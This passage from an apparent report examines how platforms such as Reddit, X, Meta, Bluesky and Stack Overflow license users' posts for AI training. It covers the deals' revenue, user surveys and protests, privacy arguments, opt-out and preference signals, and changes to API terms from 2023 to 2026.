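LinkedIn's licence, unlike Reddit's, ends when a member deletes a post, except for rights that LinkedIn has already given to others and for copies that other members have made. This difference has a limited effect on AI training, because deleting a post ends LinkedIn's right to train on it in future but does not change models already trained on it.

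Meta's licence for Facebook and Instagram also ends once the company has deleted a post from its systems. Meta trains on adults' public posts but not on private messages. In 2024 one of its executives told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had used public posts going back to 2007. Regulators in the EU and the UK pressed Meta to change its plans, and users there can object through a form. Users in the United States have no such form and can only make their posts non-public or delete them.

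### An open network

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, runs on an open protocol, and any program can read a live stream of everyone's public posts without a key or a contract. In November 2024 the company said that it did not train generative AI on its users' posts and had no intention of doing so.

That promise binds only Bluesky. Later the same month, an employee of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, published a dataset of one million Bluesky posts for machine learning research, then withdrew it after users protested. He had not needed Bluesky's permission to collect the posts. In March 2025 Bluesky proposed letting users attach machine-readable preferences to their accounts, covering generative AI, bulk datasets and two other kinds of reuse. These would record the wishes of the person who wrote each post, which a site-wide robots.txt file cannot do, but both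 methods depend on collectors choosing to respect them.

| Platform | Who may train on posts | Can the author refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Reddit and the companies it licenses | No setting in the licence |
| Stack Exchange | The company and its customers, and anyone else under CC BY-SA | No |
| X | X, xAI and X's partners | Yes, by changing a default setting |
| LinkedIn | LinkedIn and Microsoft | Yes, by changing a default setting, for future training |
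| Meta | Meta | By objecting, in the EU and the UK |
| Bluesky | Bluesky has said it does not, but outsiders can collect the posts | Proposed preference signal, with no power to block |

### Reddit's deals with Google and OpenAI

Google and Reddit announced their deal in February 2024. Google gained structured access to fresh posts through Reddit's API, with extra signals to help interpret them, and could display posts in its products as well as train on them. Google said the deal did not change how it used public pages that its crawlers could already reach. It evidently did not accept that it needed a licence for those pages, so it was paying for speed, structure and a good relationship at least as much as for permission.

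OpenAI announced its own deal with Reddit in May 2024. It also gets posts through the API in real time and can show them in ChatGPT. According to Quartz (2026), the deal lets OpenAI train its models on them. OpenAI also became an advertising partner, and Reddit can use OpenAI's models to build features for its site.

In July 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, told analysts that the data is used for training, for post-training "to teach models how to talk", for grounding and as a search index (Reddit, 2026). Post-training is the fine-tuning and preference-training stage. Grounding means giving a model relevant posts while it answers a question, so that it can draw on them directly. A buyer needs only one copy of the data for training but a constant supply for grounding and search, which explains why Reddit sells subscriptions to a feed.

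The contracts are private, but Reddit's Public Content Policy, published in May 2024, sets out conditions that Reddit says it places on its partners. They must respect users' decisions to delete posts by acting on deletion notices. They may not use posts to identify people, target advertising at them, or carry out background checks or government surveillance. These limits come from the policy. The user agreement gives Reddit a perpetual licence and does not promise authors that partners will drop their deleted posts, so Reddit could loosen the conditions without a new licence from anyone.

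### What the deals are worth

EMARKETER's *Reddit reportedly weighs ending Google content licensing deal* puts the price of Reddit's deal with Google at about $60 million a year. Sherwood News reported the same annual figure for Google and OpenAI, but its wording doesn't make clear whether that is for each company or both together.

Reddit's accounts support the higher reading. In *3. Revenue* (2026), a note to its annual report for 2025, Reddit expected to receive $118.9 million in 2026 from long-term contracts already signed, mainly for content licensing. That is close to the $120 million that two deals at $60 million each would bring in, but it isn't proof, since Reddit has other licensees.

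The commonly cited $203 million total for Reddit's licences with AI companies probably excludes its deal with OpenAI. Reddit published the total in its stock-market prospectus in February 2024, for contracts it had signed the month before, and the OpenAI deal was not announced until May. The Keyword's *Reddit explores new AI content-sharing deal with Google*, however, says the total covers licences with Google, OpenAI and others.

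Reddit reports its licensing income under "other revenue", which also includes items such as Reddit Premium subscriptions. The annual figures come from the same accounting note. The Next Web's *Reddit Q1 revenue jumps 69% to $663m, and shares rally 9%* gives the figures for the first quarter of 2026, and Reddit's July call gives those for the second. The figures for the latest quarter come from Reddit's letter to shareholders, as reported in Rijo (2026), *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*.

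| Period | Other revenue | Share of total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $15.2 million | 1.9% |
| 2024 | $114.7 million | 8.8% |
| 2025 | $140.0 million | 6.4% |
| January–March 2026 | $39 million | 5.9% |
| April–June 2026 | $43 million | 5.3% |
| July–September 2026 | $48 million | 5.4% |

Reddit's other revenue rose by almost $100 million in 2024, at the same time as the first deals. It has kept growing, and was 35% higher in the latest quarter than a year earlier, but advertising revenue has grown faster and reached $847 million in that quarter.

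The current contracts are close to expiring. At the end of 2025, Reddit expected them to bring in only $24.8 million in 2027, about as much as in two and a half months of 2026. Reddit has been seeking better terms for some time. Columbia Journalism Review, citing Bloomberg, described a proposal for dynamic pricing, under which Reddit would earn more as its posts became more important to AI answers. Reddit also wanted Google to encourage Google's users to contribute to Reddit's forums.

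In July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Reddit was considering ending Google's access to its data for training, and Reddit's shares fell about 9% over the following days. When an analyst asked whether Reddit might stop licensing to Google and OpenAI in 2027, Huffman replied that "the range of outcomes is wide". He treated training, search results and AI summaries as separate decisions, and said more companies wanted the data, for different purposes and at different scales.

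Dealing with Google is more difficult for Reddit than dealing with OpenAI because Reddit also depends on Google for visitors. Rijo reports that search traffic to Reddit fell during the third quarter, and that Reddit warned its daily audience could shrink by a low double-digit percentage in the fourth if this continued. A deal that lets Google answer questions with Reddit's posts may give people less reason to visit Reddit, which needs them to view its advertisements and write new posts.

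### Stack Overflow's deals

Stack Overflow, the company behind Stack Exchange, sells its data through OverflowAPI. It announced Google as a customer in February 2024 and OpenAI in May. Google planned to add Stack Overflow's answers to its Gemini assistant for cloud developers. OpenAI was to improve its models with the data and credit the Stack Overflow community in ChatGPT. The companies did not publish a price for either deal.

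The promise of credit is narrower than the one in CC BY-SA, which entitles each author to attribution when someone shares their answer. Crediting the community or linking to a page may not name the person who solved the problem. The contracts are private, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI and Google rely on the public licence or on the company's separate commercial rights. After the OpenAI announcement, some users tried to delete or deface their answers, and moderators restored the answers, which the company's irrevocable licence allowed.

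### Who gets paid

Authors license their posts to Reddit royalty-free, and none of the announced deals from Reddit or Stack Overflow gives authors a share of the income. Reddit's Contributor Program pays some users for awards that other users buy for them, but these payments are not a share of licensing income. Asked about the renewals, Huffman said the goal was to "maximize the value return to Reddit".

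Moderators and voters also add to the data's value without being paid. Moderators remove spam and enforce their forum's rules. Under the user agreement, their position is "unofficial" and voluntary, and they may not accept payment from third parties for moderating. Developers turn voters' choices into preference labels.

Huffman put the number of posts and comments on Reddit at 26 billion in July 2026. If Reddit had divided all of its other revenue for 2025 equally among them, each would have earned about half a cent, and someone with 1,000 comments would have received about $5 for the year. Individual payments would therefore do little for most people, and a say in how buyers use the posts may be worth more to them than the money, though this doesn't settle whether authors deserve payment. An equal division would also ignore that a careful answer from a plumber is worth more to a developer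 than a joke beneath it.

### Do the deals protect authors?

Platforms defend the deals partly as protection for users. A licensed buyer's contract requires it to honour deletions and forbids it to identify people, whereas a scraper has made no such promises. Reddit can also cut off the feed if a buyer breaks the rules. Reddit further argues that it should not give its valuable archive to some of the world's largest companies for free, which is a fair point about Google but has little to do with users' privacy.

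The protection is real, but authors can't easily check it because they can't read the contracts. If a licensee kept a deleted post, its author would have little chance of finding out, and would probably have to rely on Reddit to act against a company that pays it tens of millions of dollars a year. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into Reddit's data licensing in 2024.

Critics object that the deals reserve the best conversational data for companies that can afford it. Google and OpenAI can benefit even without exclusive contracts, because a price of $60 million a year excludes universities, non-profit developers and most start-ups. Reddit has also been closing cheaper routes to its data, including its public API and RSS feeds. Vargas (2026), in *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google*, reported that Reddit would begin testing a login-only version of the site in the last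 quarter of 2026, partly to keep AI companies from scraping it.

Huffman's remark about buyers at different scales suggests that smaller licences may become available, but Reddit has not published a price list. Columbia Journalism Review found that no major AI company had committed to honouring a proposed standard for such licences across websites.

Reddit can require anyone who receives its data to delete posts and respect privacy, whether it charges $60 million or nothing, and its rules for free API users already include deletion duties. Charging large companies while giving non-commercial developers cheap access on the same conditions would address much of the objection. This would still carry risks, because a platform can more easily supervise five large customers than five thousand small ones, and a dataset can spread beyond anyone's control once it is public.

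Closing the cheaper routes also has a downside for the users it is supposed to protect. Developers who can't buy a feed still have the old Pushshift files, and Reddit's deletion notices won't reach those copies.

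## What users expect, and ways of asking them

A user agreement records what people accepted when they opened an account, but not what they expected to happen to their posts or what they would have chosen. The evidence on those questions comes from surveys, interviews and two public protests. It is patchy, but most of it suggests that people want to be asked before their posts are used.

### Surveys and interviews

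In July 2016, two researchers surveyed Twitter users about academic studies of tweets. They recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and analysed the answers of 268 people who mainly used a public account. Of these, 61% had not known that researchers sometimes use tweets. When asked whether "researchers should be able to use tweets in research without user permission", 65% said no.

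The same people were far more willing when they imagined a researcher contacting them. For use of a tweet, 53% said they would give permission, 33% said it depended and 14% said they would refuse. At least 18% must therefore have objected to use without permission but been willing to grant it if asked.

The researchers also asked how people would feel if a study used one of their tweets in various circumstances. The remaining respondents were neutral.

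| Circumstances | Uncomfortable | Comfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody told the author | 67% | 17% |
| The author had since deleted the tweet | 64% | 16% |
| The paper quoted the tweet with the account name | 56% | 22% |
| The study covered only a few dozen tweets | 47% | 29% |
| Researchers read the tweet themselves | 37% | 38% |
| The study covered millions of tweets | 21% | 53% |
| Only a computer program analysed the tweet | 17% | 53% |

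AI training combines circumstances from both ends of this table. A developer usually uses a program to process millions of posts, which bothered people least. It also doesn't tell the people who wrote them, and its copy may include posts they have deleted, which bothered people most. But the respondents had universities in mind, and might judge a company that sells a chatbot more harshly. The survey's introduction also stated that the people whose tweets researchers use are mostly "never told", which may have made some answers more critical.

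For *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, 212 members of the public and 76 people who research or build AI were asked in 2025 whether companies "should be able to train models on publicly available data", such as social media posts, "without explicit informed consent". Among the public, 90% were opposed and 4% in favour. The practitioners were also opposed, by 64% to 31%.

The gap between the two groups is large, but the percentages are weak evidence about any wider population. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* recruited respondents through university email lists, social media, industry contacts and a survey-exchange site, and encouraged them to pass the survey on. Most were European, over half were millennials, and 30% of the public group worked in technology outside AI. The paper interprets the answers as views on the consent of copyright holders, but the question does not mention copyright, so someone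 worried about privacy would have given the same answer. Explicit informed consent is also a demanding standard, and people who oppose training without it might still accept a clear notice and an easy way to opt out.

Meta gave its users in Germany notice of its AI training and a way to opt out. The privacy campaign group noyb, which was in a legal dispute with Meta over the training, commissioned the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 of these users. According to noyb's *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025), 10% of men and 4% of women wanted Meta to train AI on their data. The 7% in the title would exclude anyone who didn't mind either way, so it does not mean that 93% objected.

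An opt-out only helps people who know they need to use it. In the survey, 73% of respondents had heard of Meta's plans, but only 40% of Instagram users remembered the in-app notification and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email. Among people aged 16 to 30, only 21% recalled Meta informing them.

The best recent evidence from Reddit is a study of unprompted posts. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 575,000 about harms from AI. About 74,000 of these concerned privacy, and training without consent was common enough to form one of four privacy categories. People described "horror" at discovering that a company had trained AI on their data, and complained about opaque opt-out procedures and settings that reset after an update.

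These counts don't show how common each view is among users. Rowe and colleagues chose the 1,000 forums with the highest proportions of posts about AI harms, and people who are content with a policy seldom post to say so. In a manual check, about 30% of the posts their filter had accepted did not describe an AI harm. The posts are still good evidence of the reasons people give, and a company could fix some of the problems they describe, such as settings that reset.

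Interviews show that opposition can be conditional. *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This* (Mahinpei, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews held between June and August 2026 with 20 people who use Bluesky or Mastodon, a network of independently run servers. The interviewers presented seven uses of generative AI, such as summarising a feed. None was about training, but several participants brought up training data as one of the technology's harms to society. One said that an "equitable way of getting consent and providing compensation" could change some of their opinions. The group is too small to show how common such views are, and it is unusual because 12 of the 20 had technical experience with these platforms.

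A survey cannot establish consent, because even if 53% of users would agree to something, a collector doesn't know which users they are, and their agreement does not bind the rest. A survey can show that a contract term would surprise the people who accepted it. In the 2016 survey, 43% thought researchers needed the user's permission to use a tweet. Nearly a quarter of that group believed Twitter's terms forbade using tweets without it, although Twitter's privacy policy named universities among the recipients of public tweets. Such surprise matters ethically, and European data protection law also gives legal weight to users' reasonable expectations.

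### Two protests

On November 26, 2024, Daniel van Strien, a machine learning librarian at Hugging Face, announced on Bluesky that he had published a dataset of one million public posts. He had collected them from the firehose, Bluesky's live stream of public activity. 404 Media reported the same day that the dataset included who had written each post and when. Its description said it was for "machine learning research and experimentation with social media data".

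Hundreds of people replied in anger. *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)*, Yan's reflection on how AI developers experienced the episode, lists accusations of theft, calls for legal action and death threats. Van Strien soon removed the dataset. It was gone by November 27, according to Silicon Republic's *Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face* (2024). He apologised for violating "principles of transparency and consent in data collection".

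Bluesky users' history helps explain their anger. *Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web* reports that a significant number had left X because it trained AI on their posts, and that many were aghast that anyone could build a training set from Bluesky. The company had said that month that it did not train generative AI on posts, and some users may have thought this meant nobody else could either. Bluesky responded to the protest by comparing itself to the open web, where outside companies do not always obey robots.txt, and said it was discussing ways for users to signal whether they consent.

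Other people then published larger copies. 404 Media's *Your Bluesky Posts Are Probably In A Bunch of Datasets Now* reported that within about a week, Hugging Face hosted datasets of two million, eight million and 298 million Bluesky posts, and at least six more. The anonymous publisher of the largest told objectors, "If you don't want to be recorded, then don't post it." 404 Media compared these with an earlier research dataset of 235 million Bluesky posts, whose creators had anonymised it and explained how people could ask for their posts to be left out. The protest had persuaded one publisher, who regretted releasing a dataset, but its publicity encouraged others to release theirs without regret.

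The other protest took place on Stack Overflow after it announced its deal with OpenAI on May 6, 2024. ITPro reported in *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers* that many authors complained nobody had asked them. One user announced a plan to "delete/deface my answers one by one", according to *Stack Overflow users sabotage their posts after OpenAI deal* (l33tdawg, 2024), a repost of Ars Technica's report. The user added that the company could evidently change its policies without consulting the people who depended on them.

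Ben, a designer at Epic Games, changed his highest-rated answers on Stack Overflow. Moderators reversed such edits, and his account was banned for seven days, according to The Decoder's *Stack Overflow community and OpenAI clash again over ChatGPT* (2024). The moderators explained that posts become part of a collective work and that users can delete them only in exceptional cases. Bilic Arar reported in *Do not delete* that users who had deleted their contributions were also warned not to do it again when they returned.

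The moderators had a reasonable case. A popular answer helps strangers every day, other people may have corrected it, and later answers may refer to it. Deleting it harms those readers and does little to OpenAI, which could find the same text in many public copies. But the protesters had no better option, because Stack Overflow didn't let them keep an answer on the site while excluding it from the data it sold. They had, however, chosen to publish under a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial reuse with credit.

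### Arguments for and against using public posts

Whether training on public posts requires their authors' consent depends a great deal on the posts. Two forums might both be readable without an account. In one, several hundred people add puns to a thread about cheese, while in the other, survivors of domestic abuse describe what happened to them and advise newcomers on how to leave safely. The second is public because someone still living with an abuser may need to find it without registering.

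People who object to training on public posts often rely on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum that judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting where the information was first shared. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) applies the theory to language models. It lists five features of a flow: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information is shared. If any of the five changes, people's expectations of privacy may change too.

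A survivor writes about herself, her former husband and her children for people in a similar position, on the understanding that they will use her story to help her or themselves. When a company trains a model on the post, the words and the people they describe stay the same, but the recipients become the company and perhaps anyone who questions the model, and the condition of mutual help no longer applies. Training on a pun about cheese changes the recipients in the same way, but its writer wanted as many readers as possible and expected them to repeat it. It's hard to name a norm that this breaks, except perhaps that people should credit the writer of a joke.

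Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity is better at detecting a change in how information flows than at deciding whether the change is wrong. She accepts that a new flow can be legitimate if it serves the purposes of the original setting better than the old one did. For example, a model trained on posts from a survivors' forum to recognise threats and coercion might help a woman who is afraid to post. Members of the forum could reasonably welcome that use, but they have no part in the decision when their platform makes a deal with a developer.

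Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train only on text that its writers explicitly meant to be fully public, now and in the future. This would exclude much of the conversation that makes forums valuable for fine-tuning. They also doubt that individuals can give informed consent, because nobody can yet tell them precisely what the risk is and because people write about one another. In their example, Alice tells Bob something private and he mentions it in his reply, so removing all of Alice's messages still leaves her secret in the data. Similarly, one woman's consent on the survivors' forum would not cover what she wrote about her sister.

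**Unread terms.** Platforms can point out that every author accepted the user agreement. But most people don't read such agreements, and the 2016 survey shows that some are mistaken about what they contain. A pun writer who skipped the licence gave up very little, while a survivor who skipped it gave a company a perpetual licence to an account of her marriage. The platform's best reply is that almost all online contracts go unread, and web services could not operate if this made them void. That is a good reason for a court to enforce the licence, but it doesn't make the licence good evidence that she agreed to a use she had never heard of.

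**The interests of communities.** A thread is the work of many people, and moderators shape the forum where it appears. A forum can lose its members' trust if they learn that a company has copied their conversations, even if most of them would not have objected individually. The moderators of the cheese forum might only ask for a link, while those of the survivors' forum might say that members would stop posting.

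Asking communities is also more practical than asking every author. Anthropic took its Reddit preference data from about fifty subreddits, and Stanford took its data from 18. A developer could write to 18 teams of moderators in an afternoon. Moderators could not license their members' words, and some would answer without consulting anyone, but they could describe the forum's rules and the likely harm from using its posts.

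Supporters of training on posts reply that users chose to publish where anyone could read them. Some respondents to the 2016 survey took this view of their own tweets. The argument is persuasive for the cheese thread, which was meant for strangers, but weak for the survivors' forum. Advising people there not to post what they want to keep private amounts to telling them to do without the forum, and people who read it without posting would lose it too.

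**Asking everyone is impracticable.** *What Parents Can See*, the study of posts about AI companions, makes this argument carefully, citing the sensitivity of contacting minors as well as scale. Asking survivors could even be dangerous, because an abusive partner who checks their phone might see a stranger's message about a post. These are strong reasons not to write to survivors, but they do not show that a company may train on survivors' posts, since it could leave those posts out.

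Researchers can partly make up for the lack of consent by limiting what they release. *What Parents Can See* withholds its labels, which would have linked teenagers' posts to emotional disclosures and made the teenagers easier to profile, but it releases the posts' ID codes so that other researchers can rebuild the collection. A company that releases a model has less control because it can't be sure what the model will repeat.

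Asking is also harder for larger datasets. Nobody could ask the writers of the 1.5 billion comments that Facebook used for pretraining. The 4,390 preference pairs used to train LLUMI, the model that drafts supportive replies for mental-health forums, came from at most several thousand people. Reaching them would be slow, and many would not answer, but survey researchers regularly contact that many people.

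Models trained on forum posts answer questions for a very large number of people, many of whom could not pay for advice. Such benefits mattered to respondents to the 2016 survey, several of whom wanted to know whether a study would help anyone. Training on the cheese thread does its writers almost no harm, so a small benefit is enough to justify it. On the survivors' forum, the benefits go to the company and its users in general, while the risk of exposure falls on the women who wrote the posts. A large total benefit doesn't by itself entitle the company to impose that risk on them. One participant in the interviews by Mahinpei and colleagues thought the technology left the benefits "in the hands of a few".

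**Each author's share is tiny**, at about half a cent a post on Reddit. This is a fair argument against individual payments but a much weaker one against letting each author choose. If one author's posts add almost nothing to a model, the developer loses almost nothing by leaving them out, so it can respect a refusal. The loss would become serious only if a large proportion of authors refused, and it would then be difficult to say that people didn't mind.

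The risk to an author is also not proportional to the author's share of the training data. Brown and colleagues point out that models are especially likely to memorise unusual passages. Unlike a common joke, a survivor's account of a particular town, injury and court date may be the only one of its kind in the data.

The arguments for training justify using the cheese thread, particularly if the platform lets people opt out, but they don't justify using the survivors' forum. A developer should get agreement in advance from both that community and the people who post there, or not train on the forum. Most forums fall somewhere between these two, but a platform-wide licence covers them all on the same terms.

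### An opt-in archive

*The Community Archive* (Duderstadt, Vendrov and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 5,374,594 posts from X, all donated by the people who wrote them. Contributors ask X for a copy of their data, which arrives by email as a file after a few days. They upload the file to the project's website, and the project adds it to a public database under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse the material for almost any purpose.

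The project's unusually frank privacy policy lists fine-tuning language models as a possible use and warns that malicious people could draw conclusions about a contributor's psychology or use the posts for targeted phishing. The project doesn't take direct messages, email addresses or deleted posts. Contributors can leave out their likes, publish only posts from a certain range of dates, and delete their archive from the website at any time. Deleting an archive doesn't remove copies that others have already downloaded, and the MIT licence allows people to keep them.

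The archive's posts come from just 244 accounts, an average of about 22,000 per account, and the most prolific fifth of contributors wrote 64% of the posts. Duderstadt and colleagues warn that contributors may be more technically inclined than other users or belong to particular professional and ideological circles. The vocabulary supports this, as the 100 new words used by the most contributors include "rlhf", short for the method of training models on human preferences, "infohazards" and "vibecamp". A model fine-tuned on the archive would learn how this group of friends and acquaintances talks, which would probably be familiar to software developers and people interested in AI but not to most other users of X.

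Requiring consent also leaves conversations incomplete. The archive includes a contributor's reply to someone else, but it includes the original message only if that person has joined too. The project replaces account names with anonymous codes, partly to protect people whom contributors mention but who never opted in, though what contributors wrote about them remains.

The archive holds less than 0.4% as many items as the Reddit collection that Facebook used for its chatbot. It is large enough for fine-tuning, where collections of a hundred thousand examples are common, but its narrow range of contributors would still be a problem. Paying people to contribute, or inviting a balanced sample of users, could widen that range at some expense. In the 2016 survey, 53% said they would let a researcher use a tweet, but contributing to the archive means requesting a data file, waiting for it and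 publishing one's whole history, which is much more to ask.

### Account settings

An opt-out system covers far more people than an opt-in one because it includes them by default. On the European websites that Lawenda surveyed, whether an AI opt-out was present depended largely on the default. If social media users behave similarly, a small number of opt-outs is weak evidence of how many people agree to AI training.

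Meta's form, like LinkedIn's setting, affects only future training. The Hamburg data protection authority's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) explains that current technology can't remove the influence of data already used. Someone who hears about the form a year late can therefore keep their posts out of later models but not earlier ones. A setting also controls only what the platform and its partners do, so it doesn't stop anyone else from scraping the posts.

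### Preferences attached to an account

Bluesky's March 2025 proposal would let users tell outside collectors whether they want their posts used for generative AI, bulk datasets, public archiving or copying to other networks. A user's choices would apply to every app built on the same protocol. According to Fediverse Report, the default would be "undefined", and each project would decide how to treat accounts that had expressed no preference. If most people never change a default, collectors would decide for most accounts.

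Under the proposal, AI teams should respect a refusal "when they see it", as quoted in BusinessGhana's *Bluesky users debate plans around user data and AI training*. Some users reacted as though Bluesky were inviting AI companies in. Molly White, who writes a technology newsletter, called it a good proposal and found that reaction strange, since the scraping was already happening. But she thought it was weak because it relies on scrapers wanting to behave well, and some AI companies have ignored robots.txt or used pirated material. She thought legal enforcement could be built on top of such signals later.

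Bluesky did not list the proposal among its plans for the following year. Its *AT Protocol Roadmap (Spring 2026)* gives priority to "permissioned data", meaning posts that only certain people can read. This would protect a support group better than a preference signal could, since outsiders would not receive the posts, but it would also hide the group from people who had not yet found it.

Independent developers have taken the idea of preferences further. One of them, ngerakines (2026), in *Add community.lexicon.preference.ai lexicon*, wrote a more detailed format, which became part of a shared community collection on April 25, 2026. It separates four uses of AI that the original proposal lumped together or left out:

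- training, including fine-tuning
- retrieving a post while a model answers a question
- generating new content from someone's posts, such as an imitation of their style
- turning posts into numerical codes for search

With ngerakines's format, a user could forbid training but let a chatbot look up and use their posts, or forbid training in general but make an exception for one company. Each choice is dated, so a developer could check whether the user refused before or after the data was collected. When ngerakines introduced the format, a simple settings page and an example program for data users were still to come.

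### Signals for websites

Two other efforts would standardise how website owners tell AI companies their preferences for a whole site. Really Simple Licensing, the proposed standard that lacked commitments from major AI companies, launched in September 2025 with support from Reddit and several publishers. It lets site owners attach machine-readable licence terms to their pages. The terms might require credit, or payment each time an AI system fetches a page or uses it in an answer. Its developers released version 1.0 that December.

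The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on AI preferences. The group is developing a common vocabulary for stating how content may be used after a page is fetched, including for AI training, and ways to attach these preferences to the page, whereas robots.txt covers only the fetching. The work was still under way in April 2026. An experimental tool from one of the organisation's events already translates the preferences of Bluesky accounts into a label attached to a web page, so a person's choice could follow their profile to readers outside Bluesky.

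*How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) studied DataComp, a collection of 12.8 billion pairs of images and text from the web. It found that owners state their wishes about the use of their data through various channels, and that current data collection does not entirely respect those wishes. Developers who want to comply have to look in several places, and those who don't can say that the signals were unclear. A common vocabulary for stating these wishes would solve this problem.

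With either standard, as with robots.txt, the website would normally set the terms for everyone who posts on it. Reddit could use Really Simple Licensing to charge for threads that the users who wrote them would give away, or to license threads they would rather withhold. To choose for themselves, users would need their own setting and a platform willing to pass it on.

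## What API terms allow, and how they tightened from 2023 to 2026

A platform's user agreement covers what the platform may do with a post. Anyone who collects posts through the platform's API also agrees to developer terms, which cover what outsiders may do with them. At the start of 2023, an approved university researcher could download ten million tweets a month for free, and a hobbyist could register for Reddit's API in a few minutes. Since then, X has barred outside developers from training large models on its posts, and Reddit has set a date for closing its public API.

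### The usual clauses

X publishes its developer terms in full, and they contain every common kind of clause.

X (2025) licenses developers to display posts in their services or to analyse them "as explicitly approved by X". They may alter a post only to format it for display. X's *Developer Policy* requires applicants to describe their planned use in writing and binds them to that description. For example, a developer approved to study how people talk about floods must ask X again before using the same posts for another purpose.

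X wants developers to share posts' ID numbers instead of their text. The recipient sends the numbers to the API and gets back the current posts, except any that their authors have deleted. Researchers call this rehydration. A developer may give one organisation up to 1.5 million ID numbers in 30 days. X's documents give different limits for sharing full text. The *Developer Policy* lets a developer give each user of a service up to 500 posts a day, while *Restricted use cases* sets the limit at 50,000 per recipient per day and adds that nobody should make the posts publicly available.

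**Sensitive traits.** Developers may not infer an X user's health, politics, religion, ethnic origin, sexual orientation, trade union membership, money troubles or criminal record, or store such an inference. The ban applies even if the inference is correct. X does allow aggregate analysis if developers store no usernames or other personal data.

A developer must remove a post within 24 hours of a written request from X or the post's author. When the contract ends, the developer must delete everything and, if X asks, prove it within ten business days.

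X may inspect a developer's records once a year, or more often if it has reasonable cause to suspect a breach. The inspection can cover the previous two years, and X can demand a signed report of where the developer is using the data. The developer agrees to cover X's losses from any use that breaks the agreement, and X limits its own liability to $50.

### X since 2023

Twitter, as X was then called, announced on February 2, 2023 that it would end free access to its API a week later. It postponed the change and introduced paid tiers at the end of March. The remaining free tier allowed posting but almost no reading. For $100 a month, a developer could read 10,000 tweets, and *Wired* reported that large customers would pay from $42,000 a month. In May the company added a tier of one million tweets a month for $5,000. It also closed its academic programme, which had given approved researchers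 ten million free tweets a month since January 2021.

Some universities had separate contracts for a bulk feed of tweets. The *i* newspaper reported that May that Twitter had told researchers using these contracts to delete the data they had collected unless they signed up at the new price. The clause requiring deletion at the end of a contract can therefore apply to data collected over years. In a survey that September by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, researchers reported 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to other platforms.

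This made training data expensive, although none of it was a rule about AI training. X at first loosened its terms instead. According to iAfrica, X changed its privacy policy in 2023 to allow AI training on public posts, then eased the restrictions on third parties in October 2024.

On June 4, 2025, about two months after Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, bought X, the platform added a line to its developer terms against using its API or content "to fine-tune or train a foundation or frontier model" (Vidonne, 2025, *X ban using its content or API*). Vidonne thinks X probably wanted to keep the posts' competitive value for its own models, and suggests that it could also sell training rights to partners of its choice. X's privacy policy already allowed for such deals, since it lets partners train on the posts of users who haven't opted out.

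X can amend the agreement at any time, and developers who keep using the API accept the new version. Changes "will not be retroactive", but the latest version governs any continuing use of the data. A developer who finished fine-tuning a model in May 2025 therefore did not break the new clause, but one who collected posts that month, kept the account open and trained in July probably did.

X has since added a pay-per-use contract, under which developers buy credits in advance and spend them on requests. It contains the same ban, so developers who pay the listed price still don't have permission to train.

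### How far X's ban reaches

X's ban covers large general models in its agreement and restricted-use rules, but any machine learning in its *Developer Guidelines* as they stood in late November 2026.

| Document | Training that X forbids | Exception for Grok | Part of the contract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer Agreement | Fine-tuning or training "a foundation or frontier model" | None stated | Yes |
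| *Restricted use cases* | The same | Yes | Yes, the agreement lists it |
| *Developer Guidelines* | Any "AI/ML training" | Yes | Not on the agreement's list |

A researcher might train a small program to sort posts written during a flood into calls for help and everything else. This would not be called a foundation model, a term usually kept for large models that people adapt to many tasks. The agreement would allow the work if X had approved the analysis, but the guidelines prohibit it.

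This difference determines whether the researcher has broken a contract. The agreement includes six other sets of rules by name, and the guidelines are not among them. X could reply that the *Developer Policy*, one of the six, requires developers to comply with "ALL X policies", and that the list after this phrase may not be complete. X also states in the guidelines that some of the requirements are legally binding, but that statement introduces the section on data handling, and the training ban is in a different section. The researcher has the better argument, because X could easily have listed the guidelines as a seventh document.

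Winning a dispute over whether the guidelines are binding might not help a researcher much. X may end any developer's access for any reason, and the researcher would then have to delete all the posts. A cautious researcher who needs continued access therefore has to treat the guidelines as binding.

### Reddit since 2023

Reddit announced new terms for its Data API on April 18, 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that they would take effect on June 19 and that Reddit's CEO, Steve Huffman, had pointed to AI companies as the reason. The Data API Terms let developers copy and display posts in an app, but did not give them the right to train a model on posts without express permission from the rightsholders, usually the users who wrote them.

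According to Search Engine Journal, Reddit confirmed that training a large language model counted as commercial access and needed its prior approval. A developer who had consent from every commenter would still have needed an agreement with Reddit.

Reddit began charging for API access on July 1. Nordic APIs' *Everything You Need To Know About the Reddit API Changes* lists a price of $0.24 per 1,000 calls for apps that made more than 100 queries a minute, with free use below that for registered apps. More than 90% of apps stayed within the free limit, but the popular ones did not. Christian Selig calculated that he would owe about $20 million a year for Apollo, his phone app for reading Reddit, and closed it on June 30.

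Almost 7,000 Reddit forums went private on June 12 in protest, including r/funny, r/gaming and r/science. The moderators were defending third-party apps and the moderation tools built into them, and Fortune's *Reddit is grappling with a user protest* (2023) also mentions worries about accessibility. AI training was a minor theme. The blackout also complicated an experiment on r/climateskeptics, described in *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025). That forum stayed open, but the researchers could not rule out that the blackout had affected its traffic and discussions.

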